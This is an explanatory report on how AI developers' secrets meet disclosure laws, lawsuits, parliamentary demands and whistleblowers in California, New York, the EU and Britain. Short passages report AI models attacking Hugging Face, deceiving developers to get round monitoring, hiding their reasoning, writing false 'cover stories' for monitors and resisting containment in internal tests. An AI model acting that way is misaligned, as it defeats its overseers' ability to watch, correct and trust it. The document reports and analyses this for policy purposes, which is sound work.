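The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is over 80 times the training compute that the company Writer reported for its flagship model. Most of the bill's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

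Most developers keep their compute secret, so outsiders often can't tell which models the law covers. The legislature anticipated this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether people outside a company can verify them.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it sets risk thresholds, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal deployment. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role in them. It can include these summaries in a system card. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

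California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public can't obtain the summaries or incident reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish combined, anonymised information about the incidents each year, leaving out anything that would compromise a trade secret.

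The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a developer's best model without the developer having to report it as a theft. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether OpenAI had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face therefore probably depended on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how "materially" is interpreted.

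The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that publishes its honest best guess would have a good defence, even if it left out its doubts. Anthropic left out its doubts in August 2026 when it wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

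New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's model. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state required this when the governor signed the law in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit could address a weakness of the California law, under which a developer writes its own framework and largely reports on its own compliance.

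### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

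A developer must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, size, training process, training compute and energy consumption. European officials can therefore demand the compute figure that Google would not disclose for the transparency index, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

Developers have further duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

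Signatories to the code give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks and an unredacted report on each model. They must report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, within five days. They publish summaries of the frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

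California therefore gives the public more of a developer's safety framework, while Europe gives officials more of the evidence behind it.

### Training data

Both jurisdictions require public summaries of training data. California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Each summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when it collected the data, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The developer can give ranges and estimates for some of these.

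AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so California would probably enforce it under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material and data from partners, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. An illustrator could not use the summary to find out whether a particular drawing was in the data.

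The European summary follows a template and is more specific. A developer must name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10 percent of domain names it copied from, ranked by amount of content. It must disclose whether it licensed data from rights holders, but it doesn't have to name them. Once a company publishes a fact in Europe, it can no longer claim that fact as a trade secret in California.

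| Law | Developers must publish | Only officials receive | Developers may withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | Trade secrets and details whose release would harm security or public safety |
| AB 2013 | High-level summary of training data | Nothing | Details beyond a high-level summary |
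| EU AI Act and code | Training-data summary, and sometimes summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation on request, full safety documents, incident reports | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

### How SB 53's redaction clause works

SB 53 lets a developer redact text when "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. It does not have to send that text to anyone, so the attorney general would have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit.

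Suppose that an invented developer's framework contains these three sentences:

- Northgate Systems maintains the network in our largest data centre.
- An alarm sounds if anyone copies more than two gigabytes an hour from the servers that hold our weights.
- We will not release a model that raises novices' success at growing a dangerous virus from 10 percent to more than 30 percent.

The developer can withhold the supplier's name only on a ground the law permits. A confidentiality agreement with the supplier, Northgate, is not one, and the clause mentions the developer's trade secrets but not a supplier's. If the name is Northgate's secret, the developer would have to argue that another law forbids publishing it. Cybersecurity is a simpler ground, because a spy who knew the name could try to bribe or hack Northgate's staff. The developer could publish "A contractor maintains the network in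 our largest data centre" and note that it removed the name for cybersecurity reasons.

The alarm also falls under cybersecurity, but the developer doesn't need to cut the whole sentence. Without the exact limit, a thief would have to guess how to stay just below it. The developer should therefore remove only "two gigabytes an hour" and explain that it removed the level at which the alarm sounds.

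The developer should leave the risk threshold unredacted. A framework has to cover thresholds, and knowing this one wouldn't help a rival build a better model. The clause does not permit redactions to avoid criticism, even though readers may think 30 percent is far too high. If the sentence also named a laboratory technique that the model had helped novices with, the developer could redact the technique to protect public safety and leave both percentages.

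A developer could avoid SB 53's redaction rules by writing a vaguer framework. The law requires it to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds, and a company might argue that this doesn't oblige it to give a number. It could put details such as a supplier's name or an alarm level in a separate internal manual. It would then have no redactions to explain and no duty under the redaction clause to retain the missing details. Developers could do the same with risk assessments, since the law requires only summaries of them. The clause works best on documents that a company has already written in detail for its own use.

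### When is forced disclosure a taking of property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had spent more than $23 million on the health and safety studies it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to get its products approved. The agency could disclose some of this data and use it to assess competitors' products.

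The justices looked at the nature of the government's action, its economic effect and whether it upset reasonable expectations on which the company had based its investment. They decided the case on expectations, and the answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

- Before October 1972, the pesticide law promised no confidentiality. Monsanto had no good reason to expect it, so disclosure was not a taking.
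- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the law warned companies how the agency might use and disclose the data. Monsanto had accepted these terms in return for permission to sell its products, so disclosure was not a taking.

Even for the middle period, the Court did not block the disclosure. Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards instead.

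A government that announces its disclosure rules in advance is in a strong position, but there are limits to what it can ask for in return for access to a market. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. The lead opinion held that permission to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts was not enough to make up for the loss of the companies' secret recipes.

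SB 53 largely avoids this problem because it lets developers redact trade secrets. AB 2013 has no such clause. It also covers systems released more than two years before the governor signed it in September 2024, so some developers chose their data without any warning that they would have to describe it. A trade-secret claim is therefore stronger for old datasets than for new ones. How much a company loses also depends on what it must publish. A list of tobacco ingredients is close to a recipe, but "public internet data" reveals little because it describes the training data of almost any language model.

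### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its complaint called datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

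xAI's objection that disclosure would reveal secrets has some merit. If a developer has found an unusual data source that makes its model much better at chemistry, for example, a rival that learns of the source can buy the same data. California replies that it wants only a high-level description and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he objected to xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Courts can accept confidential evidence under seal, so xAI may have been able to prove it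 had a trade secret without making it public.

Bernal found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* also stresses this. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with it, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, a group that supports the law.

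### Can a state make a company speak?

xAI's free-speech argument threatens more laws than its property argument does. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Much depends on which of three tests the judges apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Few laws survive.
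- Under intermediate scrutiny, it needs an important interest and a rule that serves this interest without demanding much more than necessary.
- Under a more relaxed test from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about advertising by lawyers, a state may require factual and uncontroversial information about a product if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. xAI (2026) told the Supreme Court in another case that compelled speech typically calls for this test, and that the Ninth Circuit's approach had no limiting principle. In its own appeal it argues that "consumer curiosity" is not a good enough reason to make a company speak, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). If it were, a state could demand almost any fact about any business. Judge Danielle Forrest seemed interested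 in this problem at the November hearing, when she asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

California answers that customers need the summaries to compare products and judge where a model's biases and weaknesses might come from. A hospital, for example, would want to know whether a model was trained on medical records or mostly on web pages. The summaries are also factual, and xAI can add its own comments. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about the free-speech organisation's brief in the case, also supports a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

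The state's answer is persuasive for basic facts about a product on sale, but less so for information that customers would hardly use. To demand that information, California would have to give another reason, such as public safety.

If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, companies could use the ruling against SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July 2026 that two supporters of AB 2013 predicted xAI would probably lose. They said this before the same court ruled on a different set of disclosure laws.

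On 9 November the Ninth Circuit ruled on a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups to two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires reports on the financial risks of climate change. The court let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It found that requiring them to report emissions from suppliers and customers probably violates the First Amendment, and that the law on financial risks probably does too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The ruling is preliminary. The lower court has yet to decide the merits, and either side can ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253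 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

By analogy, a state could probably require an AI developer to report its electricity use or training compute, since these are measurements of its own activity. A framework or a summary of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate-risk reports, because the company has to make predictions and judgments as well as measurements. The requirements to produce SB 53's most useful documents might therefore be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a requirement to report total compute, which SB 53 does not include. The analogy is imperfect because the climate reports cover risks to a company's finances, while SB 53 covers physical danger from the company's own product, which a state has a stronger reason to regulate.

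### Evidence in court

Someone who sues a developer can demand internal documents before the trial, in a process called discovery. The developer can't refuse merely because a document contains a trade secret, but the judge usually issues a protective order that limits who may see the material and how they may use it. The order may restrict the most sensitive documents to the other side's outside lawyers and to experts the developer has had a chance to object to. They may have to read source code on a computer without an internet connection, and they must return or destroy their copies when the case ends.

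Discovery in a lawsuit can require developers to share more internal information than any of the disclosure laws do. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched the company's training data, and a judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected that this would intrude on its users' privacy.

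The public sees this material only if a party files it with the court and the judge does not seal it. In January 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Meta's request to seal large parts of documents in a copyright case brought by authors. He concluded that Meta was trying to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information that competitors could use. The documents showed employees discussing LibGen, an online collection of pirated books, as a source of training data.

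Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) write in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a claimant who wants a court to order disclosure must show why the evidence is necessary, but often can't do so without seeing it first. They examined all 24 proceedings in which someone contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for criminal trials. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

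In one of those refusals, a California court reasoned that published articles and patents described the program's method well enough. But several versions of a program can fit the same description, and an error may be in only one of them. In 2021, a New Jersey court granted access to TrueAllele, partly because of a problem found in FST, another DNA program. After a judge ordered the release of FST's code, an audit found that the program left out some weak evidence. This omission was not apparent from the documentation and could exaggerate the likelihood of guilt.

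The same reasoning applies to a safety framework, which can describe a good testing method without revealing that the company carried it out badly. Cen and colleagues suggest that judges consider substitutes when a developer objects to handing over a model's inner workings. A claimant who can query the model freely and has enough computing power and user logs may be able to learn the same thing without them. Cofone and Strandburg would let basic statistics trigger further disclosure, so a company whose system had suspicious error rates would have to explain them or reveal more. Both proposals would help a claimant who does not yet know what to ask for.

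Discovery still depends on someone having suffered a harm that the law recognises. Cen and colleagues found that when court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws, the parties often settled. A settlement can leave the evidence permanently under a protective order.

### What investors must be told

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish a registration statement, called an S-1, with the facts a reasonable investor would consider important. It can first submit a draft confidentially, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

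On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended S-1 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a large enough acceleration. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR had written that the models Anthropic had in July might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold.

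The filing disclosed an important conclusion, that Anthropic expected AI to accelerate its work substantially, but not the measurements behind it or the methods responsible. Such a statement reveals little about the company's trade secrets, so the need to keep training methods secret is a poor reason for any developer to withhold a similar one.

Securities law also lets companies redact some contract terms. A company must file the contracts on which its business depends, which could include a large agreement for chips or computing power. It may remove terms that are not important to investors and that it treats as confidential, as long as it marks the gaps. Securities and Exchange Commission staff can ask for the full contract. A company might be able to remove a price, but not if the price is important to investors, for instance because the company would lose money at that price.

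The penalties can be much larger than under SB 53. Investors can sue over a false statement or an important omission in an S-1, generally without proving that the company intended to mislead them. If a company sold $10 billion of shares and such an omission caused them to lose a fifth of their value, the claims could reach $2 billion.

But these rules protect people who buy shares, whose interests differ from the public's. If a developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm from an accident, it has to tell its investors less about the risk than its neighbours would want to know. A developer that does not sell shares to the public does not have to file an S-1.

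## Can governments, parliaments and employees see what the public cannot?

Officials, legislators and employees can see some of what developers hide from the public. Their access protects the public only if they understand the information, can act on it and don't depend on the developer. Bank examiners, for example, read a bank's loan records in confidence and can order the bank to hold more capital.

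Even expert supervisors with legal powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had been too slow to make it act on them. Depositors did not know about the warnings because supervisors have to keep them confidential.

### The White House review framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful AI models before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration met its internal deadline of 1 August but decided not to publish the framework. On 4 August the administration presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it.

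The public knows the framework's terms only from people familiar with the talks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but one source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's staff apparently have limited access to it.

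The clearest official ground for secrecy is national security. Trump's order allows officials to classify the tests that determine which models the framework covers, and the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. There is a good case for hiding the tests themselves, because a foreign government could learn from them which abilities American intelligence agencies worry about, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold.

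This case for secrecy does not extend to the rest of the framework. Developers need to know the rules they are expected to follow, even if some methods of enforcement stay secret. A spy would gain little from learning who conducts the review, how long it lasts or what happens if reviewers find a danger. Companies' trade secrets also don't justify hiding the government's own rules. Developers would find it hard to refuse a review if customers and government agencies came to expect one, as they may, so the fact that participation is voluntary may not justify secrecy either. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, already calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

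In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the two groups that led the letter, had argued in August that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work".

Smaller and open-source developers have a further complaint, since the administration left most of them out of the preview. Large companies can plan their releases around rules that smaller ones have not read. The framework also gives unnamed "trusted partners" early access to the most powerful models, and a company can't apply if it doesn't know the criteria. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which spares their developers a review but may lead customers to prefer closed models that look government-approved. The government would also not review the Chinese open-weight models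 that worry it most.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the framework favours large companies on purpose. Officials may have consulted them only because they build most of the models in question. Publishing the definitions and the list of partners would help settle this without revealing how anyone trains a model.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the government's records under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for them. In September it received 132 pages, which were almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The first page revealed little except that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios and US chief technology officer Ethan Klein had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, argued that secret criteria invite corruption, as well as mistakes that openness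 could prevent. The case was continuing, and she expected to agree a timetable for further releases. She may still get little, because the act exempts classified material, trade secrets and many internal deliberations.

The government has considerable relevant expertise, especially in hacking, but it may have little power to act, since none of the reported terms allows it to block a release. It also told companies to submit models that were almost ready to launch, and their staff may have used those models for months by then. Such a review would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

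Independence is even harder to judge. An official could favour a friendly company by calling its model safe or a competitor's model a security risk, and outsiders would have no published standard to check the decision against. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a frontier AI bill, wants a civilian agency to do this work so that people can see and question it.

### What Britain's AI institute can tell Parliament

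Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from the leading developers since 2023, but only with their agreement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that a company will act if AISI finds the model more dangerous than the company does.

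The Next Web reports one such gap in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision to skip the tests a "worrying precedent" and thought AISI, the UK institute that runs them, had more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering for tests "has no teeth". AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so the voluntary system was still working in part.

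Members of Parliament have trouble learning about such gaps from the government. In January 2026 one member asked in a written question whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

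On 3 December another minister told the Commons that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister did not mention the model that Anthropic had withheld in September. The MP had asked whether ministers had discussed with the US government Anthropic's pause in releases and a possible American power to halt AI development. The minister mentioned regular talks on AI but did not answer either part of the question directly.

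The government has some reason not to announce each test as it begins. Rivals would learn that a developer had a new model nearly ready, and developers might volunteer fewer models. That reason no longer applies once the model is on sale. AISI could then publish a list of the models it had tested before release, without the results, and Parliament could see which were missing.

### The committee's request to Anthropic

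The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* and also seeks information from developers directly. On 13 October it took evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and immediately put it to representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as it recounted in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Hearing from the former employees first gave the MPs an advantage, because people who have worked at a developer know what to ask it.

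On 27 November Byrne asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment of how fast the company was improving its models. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was willing to accept access to the missing material in another form and that he also wanted the basis for each redaction. He gave the company a week to respond.

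Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter that the committee published. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, gave the same reason for all the redactions, that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White conceded that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. White also broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and pointed to Dario Amodei's proposals for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

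Byrne (2026) answered the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason applies mainly to publication. If the committee keeps the report secret, rivals learn nothing from it. Anthropic had already shown the material to METR, so it evidently accepted that some outsiders could read it safely.

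The company could still reasonably worry that more readers would mean more leaks. If readers act independently and each is equally likely to leak:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − chance per reader)^(number of readers)

If each of the committee's 11 members had a 1 percent chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 percent. If only two members and one adviser read it, the chance would be about 3 percent. The 1 percent figure is invented, but the calculation suggests a compromise in which a few people read the report on Anthropic's premises and take no copies.

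Anthropic would also have less legal protection than it has with METR. Nobody can sue an MP for what they say in Parliament. In 2018 Lord Hain, a member of the upper house, used the same immunity to name a businessman whom a court had forbidden the press to identify. The Commons can punish a member who leaks a committee's confidential papers, but this would not make Anthropic's information secret again.

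Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety. This is only partly fair, because speeding up rivals could endanger the public too. Anthropic had also allowed METR's study voluntarily, and a developer that had allowed no such study would have had no report to withhold. If only the most open company faces such demands, others will learn to keep evaluators out. The committee could avoid this by asking OpenAI, Google and Meta for the same kinds of evidence about their progress.

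MPs would need help to understand the report. They can appoint specialist advisers, and AISI has suitable staff, but the committee has sometimes found the institute hard to reach. In September Byrne had to ask again for a meeting he had first requested in July. With expert help, the committee could at least judge whether each redaction protected a training method or merely spared the company embarrassment. It could not order Anthropic to slow down, but it could recommend new laws, and the government normally replies within two months.

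### What powers does a committee have over a foreign company?

The House of Commons' Standing Order No. 152 gives a committee like Byrne's the power to "send for persons, papers and records". The committee normally begins with a request, as Byrne did, and can issue a formal order if the request fails. Someone who disobeys the order may be in contempt of Parliament. In practice the penalties are weak. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666, and in 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, for refusing to give evidence.

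A committee's power to order people to appear or produce documents also applies only in Britain, so it can't compel Anthropic's executives in San Francisco. It could order White to hand over the report, but White may not have a copy or the authority to release one. METR is also American, and its agreement with Anthropic limits what it can release. But Anthropic has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Parliament, because it has staff and customers in Britain and would have to follow any law Parliament passed for companies selling AI there.

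A dispute with Facebook in 2018 shows how far these powers reach. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation. That November the committee learned that Ted Kramer, whose company was suing Facebook in California, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents. It sent an official to his hotel and ordered him to hand them over. In December it published about 250 pages of the documents, although a California court had sealed them.

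The MPs got documents that Facebook had refused to make public, but only because someone carried them into Britain. Anthropic could cite the case as a reason not to trust Parliament with secrets. But that committee had not promised Facebook confidentiality, whereas Byrne's has offered to receive METR's report in confidence.

A committee of the US Congress would be in a stronger position, because it can subpoena an American company and ask the courts to enforce the order, whereas an individual member such as Representative Casar can only request information.

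### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees can learn a developer's secrets without an order or invitation, but they often promise not to reveal them. A confidentiality agreement forbids an engineer from giving a training method to a rival, for example, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if it reveals no secret.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused even though he expected to give up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

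OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that he had not known about the threat to the shares and that the company had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

OpenAI could have protected its trade secrets with an ordinary confidentiality agreement, so the extra promise not to criticize the company mainly protected its reputation. It also meant that outsiders who heard no complaints could not tell whether former employees were satisfied or afraid of losing money.

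In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

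Former employees now speak more openly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists two of them, Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, as witnesses for the October hearing.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks, also protects some employees who report dangers. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The protection applies even if nobody has broken the law, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who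 uses it.

The protection in SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works on data centres and discovers that a safeguard has failed might not qualify. It also doesn't cover reports to journalists. An employee who goes to a newspaper after the attorney general ignores a warning loses the protection, though other laws might apply.

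Since 2016, federal trade secret law has included a separate immunity for people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An employee could therefore show an official a secret training document that proved a crime, but the immunity would not cover a document that described a danger no law forbade.

The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and can protect someone who goes public if officials fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But it covers only breaches of listed laws, so someone worried about a lawful but reckless experiment might still be better protected in California. In Britain, Byrne's committee named weak whistleblower protection as one of ten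 gaps in the country's approach to AI safety.

These laws also depend on employees knowing what is happening. A developer worried about theft may let only a few dozen people work with its best model, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. An anonymous channel offers little protection in such a small group, because managers can guess who used it.

### What employees told Axios

Reporters can publish what insiders tell them much sooner than an official body can investigate it. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November 2026 and based on more than two dozen sources, described a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about the companies' unreleased models. Many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

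Some researchers thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted to stop training new models entirely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. The sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and some feared that they would put profit first.

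OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and mentioned that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Outsiders therefore learned early from the story about a debate that might otherwise have stayed inside the companies, and the companies disclosed some information in response.

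OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6 Astra support part of the account, because they also showed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Stronger models are plausibly harder still. The claim that some are impossible to control is much harder to assess, because the article does not describe the tests behind it. A model that escaped from a badly configured test environment would be less alarming than one that defeated its developer's best safeguards.

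Readers cannot tell from the number of sources how common their views are. If only 1 percent of a company's 5,000 employees were alarmed, a reporter could still find 50 worried people there, and they would be more willing to talk than colleagues who saw no problem. Two dozen sources are good evidence that a serious debate exists, but weak evidence about what most employees think.

Sources can also have mixed motives. Someone who wants a slowdown has a reason to stress the danger, and someone who owns shares may benefit if investors hear that the company has very powerful models. Readers can't allow for these motives when the sources are anonymous, though the reporter may know who they are and can compare their accounts.

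Information becomes less reliable each time someone passes it on. In October a former OpenAI researcher told Byrne's committee about an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5 percent chance of AI plotting against humanity, according to *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026). The figure reached the public third-hand. To interpret it, a listener would need to know which systems and what period the employee had in mind, and whether it was a careful forecast or a passing remark. It is useful mainly as a reason to question Anthropic, and the committee was able to do so the same afternoon.

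Leaked documents are usually stronger evidence than anonymous opinions. Vox could show readers OpenAI's contracts, so the company could not plausibly deny what they contained. OpenAI could also fix the problem at once by dropping the terms. The people who spoke to Axios described a problem that nobody yet knew how to solve, and outsiders would need test results to find out how bad it was.

Leaks can also do damage. A source who wants to prove that a model is dangerous may reveal how its developer trained it, and a reporter may not recognise which detail a rival could use. After a leak, a company may restrict access further or discourage staff from writing down their concerns. An employee who can report to an expert official with the power to investigate has less need to leak. SB 53 protects some employees who report to the attorney general, but it does not require the attorney general to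 investigate.

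## Can a claim be checked without revealing the secret?

Outsiders can often check a claim about a number, a document or the identity of a model without learning the secret behind it. For example, a regulator that wants to know whether a training run passed a legal threshold doesn't need the exact figure. The methods range from rounding a number to cryptography that takes at least 70 times as much computing as producing the answer it checks. With all of them, outsiders still have to trust somebody, though often less than before.

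### Ranges, indices and delays

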